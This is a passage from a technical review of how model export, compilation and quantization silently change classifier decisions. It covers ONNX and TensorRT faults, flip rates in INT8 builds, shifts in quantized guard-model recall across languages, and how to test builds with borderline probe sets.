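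They then looked at sequences of operators. Of the 320 mismatched models, 312 contained at least one sequence that also occurred in another mismatched model but never in a correct one. The smallest shared parts of these sequences were three to five operators long.

A plausible reason for this is that an exporter can convert two operators correctly on their own but make an error when one follows the other. The first may pass on a type or shape that the second's conversion rule doesn't handle, or an optimization may merge the two incorrectly.

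The evidence is stronger for PyTorch than for TensorFlow. The study had only 43 correct TensorFlow models for comparison, so many harmless sequences would be missing from them by chance. Jajal and colleagues also didn't test the suspect sequences on their own. All but one of the 131 PyTorch sequences occurred in three models or fewer, so the study doesn't provide a short list of combinations to avoid.

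The exporters' own tests are unlikely to catch such faults, because the models in their test suites shared only 37 sequences with the mismatched models. New ONNX versions seem to matter less, since releases that changed more operators were followed by only slightly more bug reports (a correlation of 0.34).

### Faults in other conversion tools

In *An Empirical Study of Challenges in Converting Deep Learning Models* (2022), Openja and colleagues found that conversion to Core ML, Apple's format for running models on its devices, preserved decisions less well than conversion to ONNX. They trained five kinds of network in both PyTorch and Keras, ten times each, and converted them to both formats. Conversion to ONNX changed no labels. Conversion to Core ML changed 0.70% of the labels for one image classifier trained in Keras, while its accuracy went from 85.99% to 86.01%. For another, trained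 in PyTorch, it changed 0.37% of the labels, while accuracy stayed at 81.40%.

The two text networks kept every label in both formats. Openja and colleagues did not find the cause of the Core ML changes. It could be a fault or just lower precision. Their ONNX result matches Rane's more recent finding that strict FP32 exports flipped no decisions.

Conversion between training frameworks, such as from TensorFlow to PyTorch, has a worse record. Jajal and colleagues report that Louloudakis and colleagues found failures in 10 of 36 such conversions. *FetaFix* (Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for repairing failed conversions.

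Developers' own mistakes also matter on phones. *An Empirical Study on Deployment Faults of Deep Learning Based Mobile Applications* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2021) covers 304 faults collected from Stack Overflow and GitHub, all involving Core ML or TensorFlow Lite, the predecessor of LiteRT. It excludes posts about bugs in the two tools themselves.

Almost half of the faults (147) appeared during conversion, usually with an error message. Another 110 appeared only when the app ran the model, and 39 of these gave unexpected results without an error message. Sometimes the app returned the same answer for every input. Developers could fix 19 of the 39 by correcting the code that prepares the input or reads the output. The tools have changed since, but Shin's 2026 test of image preprocessing suggests this is still a problem.

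Compilers fail in similar ways to exporters. Jajal and colleagues compare their results with an earlier study of compiler bugs led by Qingchao Shen. Of 359 bugs in the parts of compilers that load models, 63% caused crashes and 28% produced a wrong model. Errors in the algorithms were a more common cause of bugs in compilers than in exporters. Jajal and colleagues suggest that this is because compilers also have to optimize the model for specific hardware.

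### How researchers test converters

Researchers also search for faults by automatically generating test models and comparing outputs. *NNSmith* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2022) builds random models one operator at a time. A constraint solver checks that each new operator fits, for example that the dimensions of two matrices allow multiplication. NNSmith also varies the operators' settings, because the solver tends to choose the smallest allowed values and some bugs don't appear when every dimension is 1.

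NNSmith then searches for weights and inputs that don't produce infinities or NaNs, which would make a comparison meaningless. With random values, these appear in 57% of models with 20 operators. Finally, it compiles each model and compares its output with PyTorch's.

This method found 72 bugs in PyTorch's exporter, ONNX Runtime, TensorRT and TVM, an open-source compiler. In one silent fault, PyTorch exported an operator called Clip with a data type that the chosen ONNX version does not support. Most compilers would reject the file, but TensorRT could compile it and return wrong results. After Liu and colleagues reported a bug in how PyTorch exported another operator, Log2, PyTorch's developers found 37 similar bugs. Of the bugs in the compilers' transformation steps, 86% appeared only in models with more than one operator, which supports the explanation based on sequences.

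Random models rarely contain the exact operator pattern that triggers a given optimization. In *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore present OATest, which extracts these patterns from compiler developers' tests for each optimization and inserts them into random models from NNSmith. If a pattern doesn't fit, OATest adds operators that change the shape or data type of its input.

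In two weeks of testing on each compiler, OATest found 56 new bugs, 40 in TVM and 16 in ONNX Runtime. One of the silent faults that ONNX Runtime's developers confirmed was in the code that optimizes quantization steps. A fault like that could affect a classifier only after quantization.

Louloudakis and Rajan (2025), in *DiTOX*, instead kept the models fixed and varied the optimizations. Their tool, previously called OODTE, tests the ONNX Optimizer, which is separate from ONNX Runtime and rewrites ONNX files using up to 47 kinds of pass. The tool runs 130 published models on standard test data before and after optimization. When the results differ, it applies the passes one at a time to find the one responsible.

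| Tool | What it varies | What counts as a failure | Crashes | Silent faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNSmith (Liu and colleagues) | Operators, connections, settings and data types | A crash, or an output too far from PyTorch's | 55 | 17 |
| OATest (Shen and colleagues) | The surroundings of patterns that trigger optimizations | A crash, or outputs more than 0.001 apart under different optimizations or hardware | 36 | 6 |
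| DiTOX (Louloudakis and Rajan) | Optimization passes on published models | A crash, an invalid model or a changed output, including the order of the top 10 labels | 12 | 2 |

The OATest row includes only the 42 bugs that developers have confirmed. DiTOX found one further bug, which only caused warnings.

With its default settings, the ONNX Optimizer crashed or produced an invalid model for 12 of the 130 models. After optimization, 28 of 93 image classifiers gave different labels somewhere in their top 10, but the top label never changed. For half of the affected architectures, the difference was 0.02%, or about one image in 5,500. Rounding could explain a change that small if two unlikely labels had almost equal scores.

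In one version of ResNet-50, the top 10 labels changed for 13% of images and the top 5 for 2%. Louloudakis and Rajan attribute this to the optimizer, which silently upgraded older files to a newer format version. In two other models, a pass that should have merged batch normalization into the preceding convolution left several separate operators. A safety service that applies a threshold to each category also depends on the lower scores, so checking only the top label is not enough.

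These tools can miss changes that matter for a safety classifier, because they have to tolerate ordinary rounding. Liu and colleagues describe a model that applies the logistic function and then rounds down. If the logistic function returns a number just below 1 in PyTorch and exactly 1 in the compiled model, the final outputs are 0 and 1. They count this as a false alarm because the compiler has done nothing wrong, but in a safety classifier with a threshold at that point, the same difference would flip the decision.

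A tester can also check mathematical properties of the output, an approach that *Tensor-Algebraic Property Skeletons* (2026) automates with AI agents. It exposed a fault in how ONNX-MLIR, another compiler, implements an operator that moves neighbouring pixels into separate channels. For a 2 × 2 image whose two channels hold a, b, c, d and e, f, g, h, the correct output order is a, e, b, f, c, g, d, h, but ONNX-MLIR returned a, b, c, d, e, f, g, h. The values and shape were correct, but the next layer would multiply most of the values by the wrong weights. Another check found an addition fault that comparisons with a reference had missed. The faulty compiler scaled the first input before adding the second, so swapping the inputs would change the result.

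### Two silent faults in Torch-TensorRT

Torch-TensorRT compiles PyTorch models with NVIDIA's TensorRT. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced two documented Torch-TensorRT faults and counted the predictions each one changed.

The first fault is in the conversion of `grid_sample`, an operation that reads an image at a list of coordinates, for example to rotate or enlarge it. The converter used nearest-neighbour interpolation where the model specified bilinear (issue 3674 in the project's bug tracker). The two methods differ when a coordinate falls between pixels, which happens often. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the surrounding pixels, while nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest one. If two neighbouring pixels have brightness 0 and 100, and the coordinate is 40% of the way from the first to the second, bilinear interpolation gives 40 and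 nearest-neighbour gives 0.

Li and colleagues tested this on a handwritten-digit classifier that adjusts each image before classifying it. The original model was 99.0% accurate. The faulty build changed 52 of 10,000 predictions, and the fixed build changed none.

A test suite could miss this fault for several reasons. Both kinds of interpolation return outputs of the same shape and type, so nothing crashes. They also return the same values if a test samples the image only at pixel centres. Many standard image classifiers don't contain the operation, so a suite built from them would never run it.

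Testing the whole model may not reveal the fault if the test is small or measures only accuracy. A random sample of 100 images has a 59% chance of containing none of the changed predictions. Even on all 10,000 images, accuracy can't change by more than 0.52 percentage points, so a team that accepts a one-point loss would approve the build. The change in accuracy is smaller if some of the new predictions correct earlier errors.

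Comparing the outputs numerically would probably have revealed the fault much sooner, because the wrong interpolation changes pixel values even when the prediction stays the same. Numerical tolerances therefore help testers find faults. If an FP32 build differs from the reference by far more than rounding would cause, the tester should investigate even if no verdict has changed.

The second fault affects some image models that use window attention, which relates each part of a picture to others in the same region. It appears when a reshape follows a linear layer that processes a four-dimensional tensor in "channels-last" order, which stores each pixel's channel values together (issue 4379). Li and colleagues trained a small model of this type on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and compiled it in FP16. The faulty build changed 1,942 of 10,000 predictions. When they rewrote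 the attention output in an equivalent form that avoids the fault, only 3 changed.

Almost any test on a reasonable number of images would reveal a change in 19% of predictions. A few hand-picked examples might not, because the fault affects some images far more than others. When Li and colleagues made many slightly altered copies of 30 test images, the faulty build's predictions differed from the original's on 99% of the copies of one image and none of the copies of another. In their setup, the fault appeared in FP16 builds, so a team that tested only an FP32 build could have missed it.

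### Model features that call for extra checks

A standard text classifier exported in FP32 is at the low-risk end. Openja and colleagues saw no changed labels in their text networks, and Louloudakis and Rajan found that the ONNX Optimizer barely affected text models. Other models need tests aimed at the features where faults have appeared:

- **Image resizing, rotation or sampling inside the model.** The tester should include pictures of odd sizes and shapes, so that the model has to interpolate between pixels.
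- **Operations that rearrange data,** such as reshapes and transposes. Test inputs should have a different value at every position and in every channel. With a blank image, a build that mixes up positions still gives the right answer.
- **Attention code that departs from the standard form.** The comparison has to use the precision of the deployed build, because a correct FP32 build doesn't rule out a fault in FP16.
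- **Whole-number inputs and masks,** which text classifiers use for token numbers and padding. Type and shape mistakes caused 41 of the 65 silent faults in Jajal and colleagues' sample. Very short texts, texts at the maximum length and batches of mixed lengths are the most useful tests here.
- **Convolutions followed by batch normalization, and old ONNX files.** Running the model with and without optimization shows whether the optimizer is at fault. For a file that uses ONNX operator sets 7 to 9, it is safer to export the original model again than to let a tool upgrade the file.
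- **A threshold or rounding step inside the model.** The build should also return the score from before that step. Otherwise the tester can't tell a tiny rounding difference from a serious fault.
- **Custom layers and unusual combinations of operators.** Testing a layer on its own is not enough, because the fault may depend on the operators next to it. The tester should also compare the complete models on realistic inputs.

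## Verdict changes when the converter works as documented

A converter with no bugs still changes some verdicts, because quantization rounds the model's numbers on purpose. Rane, whose FP32 control runs set the noise floor described earlier, also measured most directly how many verdicts change. Rane converted five public classifiers with ONNX Runtime, TensorRT, ExecuTorch and LiteRT, following each tool's documentation. Four sort photographs into 1,000 classes: MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet-B0 (small networks meant for phones), the larger ResNet-50, and DeiT-tiny, a vision transformer. The fifth, DistilBERT, is a small text encoder trained to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

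None of these is a safety classifier, though DistilBERT is built like one. Rane counted a flip whenever the converted model's most probable class differed from that of the PyTorch model in FP32. Because DistilBERT has only two classes, this is the same as using a threshold of 0.5. Rane recorded the hypotheses and the criteria for judging them before the main runs, so the record includes the claims that failed as well as those that held.

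### Flips at each precision

Rane's 34 strict FP32 conversions changed no verdicts on the 7,854 images and 1,938 sentences. TensorRT's default build, which allows TF32, changed nine verdicts for MobileNetV3, five for DeiT, three for EfficientNet, one for ResNet-50 and none for DistilBERT. That is at most 0.11% of inputs for any model, but a team that believed it had converted "in FP32" would have expected no changes. TensorRT's FP16 builds changed the verdicts on between 10 and 26 images per model and on no sentences.

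INT8 quantization changed far more verdicts. The table covers the INT8 builds of the image models, which all use static quantization with 256 training images for range calibration. The last column shows how often two builds disagreed when Rane changed only those 256 images.

| Model | Converter | Flip rate | Accuracy change (points) | Disagreement after new range calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
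| ResNet-50 | ONNX Runtime | 4.07% | −0.15 | 3.44% |
| ResNet-50 | TensorRT | 8.11% | −1.86 | 6.57% |
| ResNet-50 | ExecuTorch | 2.48% | −0.48 | 1.73% |
| ResNet-50 | LiteRT | 2.42% | −0.42 | 1.60% |
| DeiT-tiny | ONNX Runtime | 9.73% | −0.80 | 11.18% |
| DeiT-tiny | LiteRT | 3.65% | −0.06 | 4.16% |
| MobileNetV3 | ONNX Runtime | 26.48% | −13.81 | 29.25% |
| MobileNetV3 | TensorRT | 73.07% | −55.35 | 76.17% |
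| MobileNetV3 | ExecuTorch | 10.19% | −2.57 | 9.33% |
| MobileNetV3 | LiteRT | 10.68% | −2.76 | 9.63% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | ONNX Runtime | 72.93% | −59.69 | 67.90% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | TensorRT | 98.13% | −84.25 | 93.54% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | ExecuTorch | 16.97% | −9.33 | 12.55% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | LiteRT | 17.44% | −9.60 | 12.29% |

The documented recipes broke both phone networks, in some cases completely, which any accuracy check would catch. Changed decisions are harder to detect in the four builds whose accuracy Rane judged equivalent to the original's, meaning that the 95% confidence interval of the change in accuracy lay within one point either way. These builds, three of the ResNet-50 builds and LiteRT's DeiT build, flipped between 2.42% and 4.07% of decisions.

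ONNX Runtime's DeiT build missed Rane's criterion because its interval reached down to −1.31 points. A team with a one-point tolerance that looked only at the measured loss of 0.80 points would have accepted this build, which changes almost one decision in ten.

Three combinations are missing because the tools failed. TensorRT could not build INT8 versions of DeiT or DistilBERT, and ExecuTorch's INT8 version of DeiT exported without errors but did not load.

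For DistilBERT, every flip turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, so the flip rate and the accuracy change together determine how many went each way:

| DistilBERT build (INT8) | Flips among 1,938 sentences | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExecuTorch, dynamic | 5 (0.26%) | 2 | 3 | +0.05 |
| LiteRT, 8-bit weights only | 13 (0.67%) | 6 | 7 | +0.05 |
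| ONNX Runtime, dynamic | 34 (1.75%) | 26 | 8 | −0.93 |
| LiteRT, static | 41 (2.12%) | 23 | 18 | −0.26 |
| ONNX Runtime, static | 914 (47.16%) | 830 | 84 | −38.49 |

The last row supports ONNX Runtime's advice to use dynamic quantization for transformers. Static quantization doesn't always do them serious damage, though, since LiteRT's static build lost only a quarter of a point. ONNX Runtime's dynamic build changed the verdict on about seven times as many sentences as ExecuTorch's dynamic build, and most of its changes were new errors.

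Rane's rates may not apply directly to a deployed product. ExecuTorch and LiteRT ran on an x86 processor instead of a phone, and the photographs came from only 20 of the 1,000 classes. An engineer who tuned the recipes would probably also get fewer flips.

### Why accuracy hides the changes

ONNX Runtime's INT8 build of ResNet-50 changed about 320 decisions. It corrected 102 of the original's errors, introduced 114 new ones, and replaced one wrong label with another in the rest. The net loss is 12 images out of 7,854, which is the 0.15 points in the table.

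The flip measure comes from *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024), which counts only answers that change from right to wrong or wrong to right. By that definition, the ResNet-50 build has 216 flips, not 320. For a safety classifier that only flags or passes, the number of flips equals the number of changed answers unless some outputs are invalid. The two counts can differ for a classifier that names the type of harm, where a change from "hate" to "violence" may send a post to a different review team.

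Dutta and colleagues at Microsoft Research applied six quantization schemes to chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families and tested them on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within about two points of the 16-bit original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only a scheme with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations had a negligible number of flips. When they removed layers or individual weights, flips also rose steadily while accuracy barely changed.

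Dutta and colleagues attribute the balance between new errors and corrections to the margin, which they measure as the gap in probability between the two leading options. One would otherwise expect more new errors than corrections, because any change to a right answer on a four-option question makes it wrong, while a wrong answer can change to another wrong one. But wrong answers tend to have smaller margins, so they change more easily. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the average margin was 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of this model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

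Suppose such a model starts with 600 right answers out of 1,000. Thirty of them become wrong, and about 53 of the 400 wrong answers change. Accuracy stays the same if 30 of those 53 become right. Chance alone would make only one in three right, but the changes aren't spread evenly across the other options, because some already scored close to the model's original choice.

With a threshold and two classes, the balance between new errors and corrections doesn't depend on the margins of right and wrong answers. Suppose 70% of the messages near the threshold are harmful, and rounding pushes 20 of them below it and 20 others above. Of the 20 that drop, 14 are harmful and become misses, while 6 are harmless and stop being false alarms. Of the 20 that rise, 14 are harmful and are now caught, while 6 are harmless and are now blocked. The result is 20 new errors and 20 corrections, and these totals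 would be the same for any share of harmful messages. If all 40 had dropped, there would be 28 new misses and only 12 corrections, so accuracy would fall. But if harmful and harmless messages were equally common near the threshold, even this one-sided shift would leave accuracy unchanged.

Dutta and colleagues argue that flips matter even when the new errors and the corrections balance, because a quantized model is supposed to replace the original without anyone noticing. They accept that accuracy may be enough when the benchmark closely matches the real task, and on traffic that closely matches the test set, the build protects users about as well as the original did. They separate capability measures, such as accuracy, from distance measures, which show how far the new model's behaviour has moved from the original's. Flips are one distance measure. Another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,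 which compares the two models' full probability distributions and had a rank correlation of 0.981 with flips on MMLU.

For a safety classifier, a build's distance from the reference matters because the developers have usually tested more than accuracy. They may have checked error rates by language and type of harm, or asked testers to look for ways around the model. They ran those tests on the reference, so the more verdicts a build changes, the less anyone can assume that those results still hold.

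### A new calibration sample makes a new build

The last column of the image table shows how much the results depend on the sample used for range calibration. ONNX Runtime's two ResNet-50 builds disagreed with each other on 3.44% of images, nearly as often as the first build disagreed with PyTorch. LiteRT's two DeiT builds disagreed with each other more often than the first build disagreed with PyTorch.

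Two builds with independent errors of equal size would disagree with each other about 1.4 times as often as with PyTorch, because the difference between two independent errors is √2 times as large as one of them. For ONNX Runtime's ResNet-50 builds the ratio is 0.85, so the builds share part of their error. The shared part is probably the rounding of the weights, which doesn't depend on the sample images. For LiteRT's DeiT builds the ratio is 1.14, so they share less of their error.

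Rane drew only two samples, so nobody knows how much flip rates would vary over many, but a flip rate applies only to the file it was measured on. A team that repeats range calibration for each release gets a different set of flips each time, even if the trained weights and converter stay the same, so it needs to test each new file.

### Which inputs flip

Where accuracy held up, the flips were concentrated among inputs where the original model's top class led by only a small margin. For one photograph, PyTorch gave probabilities of 0.14 for golden retriever and 0.12 for cocker spaniel, while LiteRT's INT8 build gave 0.12 and 0.16. For LiteRT's DeiT build, 84% of the flips came from the tenth of images with the smallest margins.

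Rane summarized the pattern with the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen flipped input has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen unflipped one. An AUROC of 0.5 means that margins don't predict flips, and 1 means that they separate the two groups perfectly. The AUROC was 0.90 to 0.97 for ResNet-50, 0.92 to 0.96 for DeiT and at least 0.98 for DistilBERT's three dynamic builds.

Rane had predicted an AUROC of at least 0.85 for every image model, but it fell as low as 0.68 on MobileNetV3 and 0.63 on EfficientNet. A build that gets most images wrong changes confident decisions as well as doubtful ones. Small margins therefore indicate which verdicts are at risk when the build basically works, but a large margin doesn't protect a verdict when the build is broken.

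Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) tested 50 quantized language models for social bias and also found that uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change after quantization as confident ones. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased even when the overall bias score stayed the same.

Different converters also flipped many of the same inputs. ExecuTorch flipped 195 of the ResNet-50 images and LiteRT flipped 190. About 150 images were in both sets, 31.8 times the roughly 5 expected if the sets were unrelated. This pair may be a special case, because both tools use similar CPU routines, but every pair of converters shared ResNet-50 flips at least 6.8 times as often as chance would predict. An image that one converter flips is therefore a good test image for another. The excess overlap disappeared for the badly broken builds because, when one build flips 98% of all images,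 another build's flip rate among those images can't be much higher than its rate across all images.

Rane also found no single type of operator that accounted for the flips. Returning every quantized operator to floating point repaired at least 95.7% of the flips, but returning only one type repaired at most 61%. That maximum was for the additions in ResNet-50's skip connections, and it overstates their role, because drawing a new calibration sample alone reversed 41% of the same flips.

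Some INT8 models stay very close to their source. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes small vision transformers trained with quantization-aware training and exported to ONNX. Across 964,920 comparisons between a source model and its INT8 version, the largest logit error on an image had a median of 0.0002 and was below 0.015 in 99% of cases. The source model had already been through quantization-aware training, so the comparison leaves out any labels changed by that training.

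In that study, no label changed if the margin was more than twice the largest logit error on the image. The same limit applies to any model, because the highest logit can fall and the second-highest can rise by at most the largest error each. If a label change violates this rule, the comparison code is wrong.

### A probe set of borderline inputs

If flips cluster at small margins, testing on small-margin inputs should reveal them sooner. Rane set aside 2,000 training inputs for each model, ran the PyTorch original on them and kept the 200 with the smallest margins as a *borderline probe set*. Rane chose them before converting anything, so the choice couldn't favour a particular converter.

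The rule raised an alarm if even one probe's decision flipped. It flagged all 40 image builds and all six text builds that flipped decisions on at least 0.5% of the full evaluation set. It raised no alarms on the exact FP32 conversions, as expected, since a build that reproduces 7,854 decisions will very likely reproduce 200 more.

Two hundred randomly chosen inputs did almost as well on images, catching 38 of the 40 builds, but they caught only four of the six text builds. They did well on images partly because many of the image builds were so badly damaged that almost any test would expose them. The 40 image builds also come from only four models, so a perfect score on them is weaker evidence than it sounds.

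Borderline probes have a clearer advantage for builds with few flips. LiteRT's INT8 build of ResNet-50 flipped 51 of the 200 borderline probes but only 10 of 200 random ones. If a build flips 0.5% of ordinary inputs, a random set of 200 has a 37% chance of containing no flips. If borderline inputs flip five times as often, a set of 200 borderline inputs has less than a 1% chance of containing none.

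Ranking the builds by the number of flipped probes also gave nearly the same order as the full evaluation, with rank correlations of 0.988 for images and 0.999 for text, compared with 0.958 and 0.838 for random probes. This ranking is probably the more useful result for a team that intends to quantize. The alarm rule tests for exact agreement, so it would have rejected every INT8 image build that Rane made, including the four with equivalent accuracy. A team that can tolerate some flips has to decide how many probes may change, and can use the count to choose between recipes.

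The probe set needs some changes for a safety classifier:

- The tester should choose inputs by their distance from the threshold in use, not by the gap between the two leading classes.
- If the service has a separate threshold for each category of harm, each category needs its own probes. An input that is borderline for hate speech may be nowhere near the threshold for self-harm.
- The pool has to contain enough harmful messages. Two hundred borderline probes that are all harmless can reveal false-alarm flips but no missed-harm flips.

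The share of probes that flip is a poor estimate of the rate users will see. For LiteRT's ResNet-50 build, 25.5% of probes flipped, compared with 2.42% of the evaluation images.

### Language models that return a decision

Generative guard models are much larger than Rane's classifiers, and their reference versions usually run in 16 bits. The closest evidence on how their individual verdicts change comes from language models that choose among fixed options. *Chinese Decision* (2026) presents three such models, with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters. Each assigns a probability to every option in a single pass, much as a guard model does with "safe" and "unsafe".

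On 307,900 decisions, converting these models from BF16 to the 8-bit format Q8_0 moved accuracy by at most 0.018 points. The leading option changed in 0.81% to 1.08% of cases, depending on the model. Between 948 and 1,240 decisions changed from right to wrong, and a number in the same range changed from wrong to right. The largest shift in a single probability was between 0.17 and 0.28, enough to move a score well past a threshold.

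Answers given as a score on a scale changed more often, in about 3% of cases, because neighbouring levels often have similar probabilities. A moderation service that grades severity from 0 to 6 could have the same problem.

Some verdicts changed before any quantization. Developers often adapt a language model by training a small set of extra weights (a LoRA adapter), then merge them into the main weights to simplify deployment. Merging rounds the combined weights to BF16, and in these models it changed the leading option in 0.45% to 0.68% of decisions. If the developers evaluated a guard model with a separate adapter, merging is a conversion step and needs its own comparison. Changing the software that ran the 4-billion-parameter model also changed 10 of 1,200 decisions, the same number as changing the precision did.

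*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) counts flips in two other decision models against such a baseline. For the smaller one, Clef-flash, the Q8_0 build changed 183 decisions, or 0.59%. Of these, 83 went from right to wrong, 82 from wrong to right, and 18 from one wrong answer to another, so right answers fell by one. Ordinary server changes can also cause flips. Without quantization, changing the inference software or the batch size changed 66 to 75 decisions, more than a third as many as the Q8_0 build did.

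The larger model, Clef, has 27 billion parameters. Its noise floor was 130 to 156 decisions, about twice the smaller model's. Its 8-bit builds changed 1.7 to 4 times that many decisions. A 4-bit build changed 1,000 decisions (3.20%), yet its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the original's.

The rate can be much higher when a model has low confidence in most of its answers. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, simulated quantizing Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and tested it on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy before quantization was 49.6%. Rounding the weights to 8 bits changed 5.0% of its answers but left accuracy at 49.5%. A 6-bit copy had 49.8% accuracy but gave different answers from the 8-bit copy on 15.8% of questions. At 4 bits, with one scale for every 128 weights, half the answers differed and accuracy fell to 36.8%.

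Dutta and colleagues also found fewer flips on easier tasks and, usually, in larger models. Flip rates from hard question-answering tests are therefore probably higher than a guard model's flip rate on ordinary traffic, though they may be realistic for the ambiguous messages in that traffic.

### Published results for quantized guard models

Published tests of quantized guard models mostly give totals for each test set. Even so, some sets changed far more than the average.

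The figures in the next table come from the model card for Fedorov and colleagues' phone version of Llama Guard 3-1B. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged inputs that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful inputs that the model flags. XSTest is a set of prompts for checking whether a model objects to harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Test set | F1, original 1B | F1, INT4 | False alarms, original 1B | False alarms, INT4 |
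|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.899 | 0.904 | 9.0% | 8.4% |
| French | 0.939 | 0.873 | 1.2% | 7.2% |
| German | 0.845 | 0.835 | 3.6% | 14.5% |
| Hindi | 0.680 | 0.564 | 5.7% | 11.4% |
| Thai | 0.749 | 0.831 | 7.8% | 11.4% |
| Portuguese | 0.763 | 0.830 | 11.4% | 10.9% |
| XSTest | 0.821 | 0.737 | 6.8% | 15.2% |

The INT4 model raised more false alarms than the original in seven of the ten languages on the model card, and about four times as many in German. A team that tested only in English would have concluded that the INT4 model was slightly better.

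In Thai, F1 and false alarms both rose, so the model must also have caught more of the harmful messages. It flags more harmful and harmless messages, as it would with a lower threshold. In Hindi, F1 fell and false alarms rose.

These changes can't be attributed entirely to quantization, because the INT4 model is also smaller and was trained separately. Isolating the effect of 4-bit rounding would require training the same smaller network without it and comparing the two. The table shows what changed for users of the deployed model, but it is poor evidence about the effect of quantization alone.

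Red Hat AI offers a cleaner comparison. It quantized Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter model from Meta, without retraining or shrinking it, and tested the builds on 39 datasets. The 4-bit build stores only the weights in 4 bits, while the Red Hat AI INT8 build also rounds the activations. The FP8 build, which Red Hat AI made without any sample data, also uses 8 bits for both. These are the recall figures for the average and for some of the sets that changed most:

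| Test set | Original | FP8 | INT8 | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 39 sets | 0.571 | 0.573 | 0.568 | 0.563 |
| DecodingTrust Stereotypes | 0.419 | 0.430 | 0.424 | 0.370 |
| I-CoNa | 0.719 | 0.713 | 0.708 | 0.685 |
| HarmfulQA | 0.231 | 0.232 | 0.217 | 0.210 |
| I-Physical-Safety | 0.340 | 0.330 | 0.310 | 0.330 |
| MITRE | 0.495 | 0.521 | 0.502 | 0.480 |
| I-Controversial | 0.425 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.450 |

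The 4-bit build lost less than one point of recall on average, but it lost 4.9 points on the stereotype set, so it misses about one in eight of the harmful statements there that the original caught. Some of the other changes are probably noise from small sets. For example, the gain of 0.025 on I-Controversial could be a single prompt in a set of 40.

With the 4-bit build, recall fell on 28 of the 39 sets and rose on eight, whereas with FP8 it fell on 11 and rose on 19. If 4-bit rounding only added random errors, recall should rise about as often as it falls, so this build is probably biased toward answering "safe". The sets overlap in subject matter, so they aren't 39 independent tests, but the precision results also suggest a bias. On XSTest and Toxic Chat, which also contain harmless messages, the 4-bit build's precision rose as its recall fell, as expected of a model that flags less overall.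 On Toxic Chat the two changes offset each other, leaving F1 at 0.433. A new threshold might correct a uniform bias, but probably not the much larger loss on stereotypes.

In *SafeVision*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter guard model that classifies images according to a written policy. They quantized only the key-value cache, where a language model stores intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed. With a 4-bit cache, accuracy on their main test set fell from 92.0% to 91.3%.

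The losses were larger on sets devoted to one kind of harm. Accuracy fell from 97.0% to 87.8% on pictures of cigarettes, from 88.6% to 83.1% on violence and from 82.2% to 77.7% on self-harm. The drop amounts to about 36 of the 395 cigarette images and a net loss of about 600 of the more than 11,000 violence images. Accuracy on a weapons set rose from 98.9% to 100%, a difference of one image out of 89. The main test set probably showed smaller losses because it resembles the training data, which makes the model's predictions more confident. Against these losses, the time per image fell by less than 3%, from 0.313 to 0.305 seconds.

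Vendors don't always publish a comparison between a quantized model and the original. PointGuard AI's *LFM2.5 1.2B Instruct INT8* is a quantized language model that the company pairs with a separately trained adapter to detect policy violations. The pair reached 96.4% accuracy on 558 examples and missed 4 of 279 violations. Without the same figures for the unquantized model, a customer can't tell whether quantization caused any of those misses. The company warns that quantization can change how well predicted probabilities match actual outcomes, and tells customers to test the exact adapter, software and thresholds they will use.

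Refusal results from chat models don't measure a classifier's verdicts, because a refusal is a written reply. They also vary by model. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), a 4-bit Llama model refused more harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, while a 4-bit Qwen model refused fewer. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the model whose medical accuracy best survived 4-bit quantization had the largest drop in refusals. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) attributes 1.1 points of a 4.7-point drop in refusals to errors in the program that detected them. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), one quantization method made 99.8% of a Gemma model's outputs invalid.

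None of these studies counts changed verdicts for a guard model at the threshold its operator uses. Rane and the studies of decision models compare individual answers, but always the most probable one. The guard-model results are totals, which give only a minimum number of changed verdicts. On the stereotype set, Red Hat AI's 4-bit build changed at least 4.9% of verdicts, and the true figure could be several times that if the build also caught statements that the original missed.

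A flip rate based on the most probable answer can also mislead an operator who uses a different threshold, because more or fewer messages may score near that threshold. A team that saves both models' scores for every test message can count the flips at any threshold without running the models again.

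## How many test inputs are enough

A flip count from a test set is only an estimate of what users will see. How many inputs a team needs depends on which of these questions it wants to answer:

| Question | What to count | Method |
|---|---|---|
| How often do verdicts change? | Flips among all inputs tested | Upper confidence limit on the flip rate |
| Is the build worse than the reference? | New errors against corrected errors | One-sided McNemar test |
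| Is it no worse than a stated limit? | The net loss and its uncertainty | Non-inferiority test |

### How often verdicts change

Suppose a tester runs n inputs and sees no flips. If the true flip rate is p and the inputs are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

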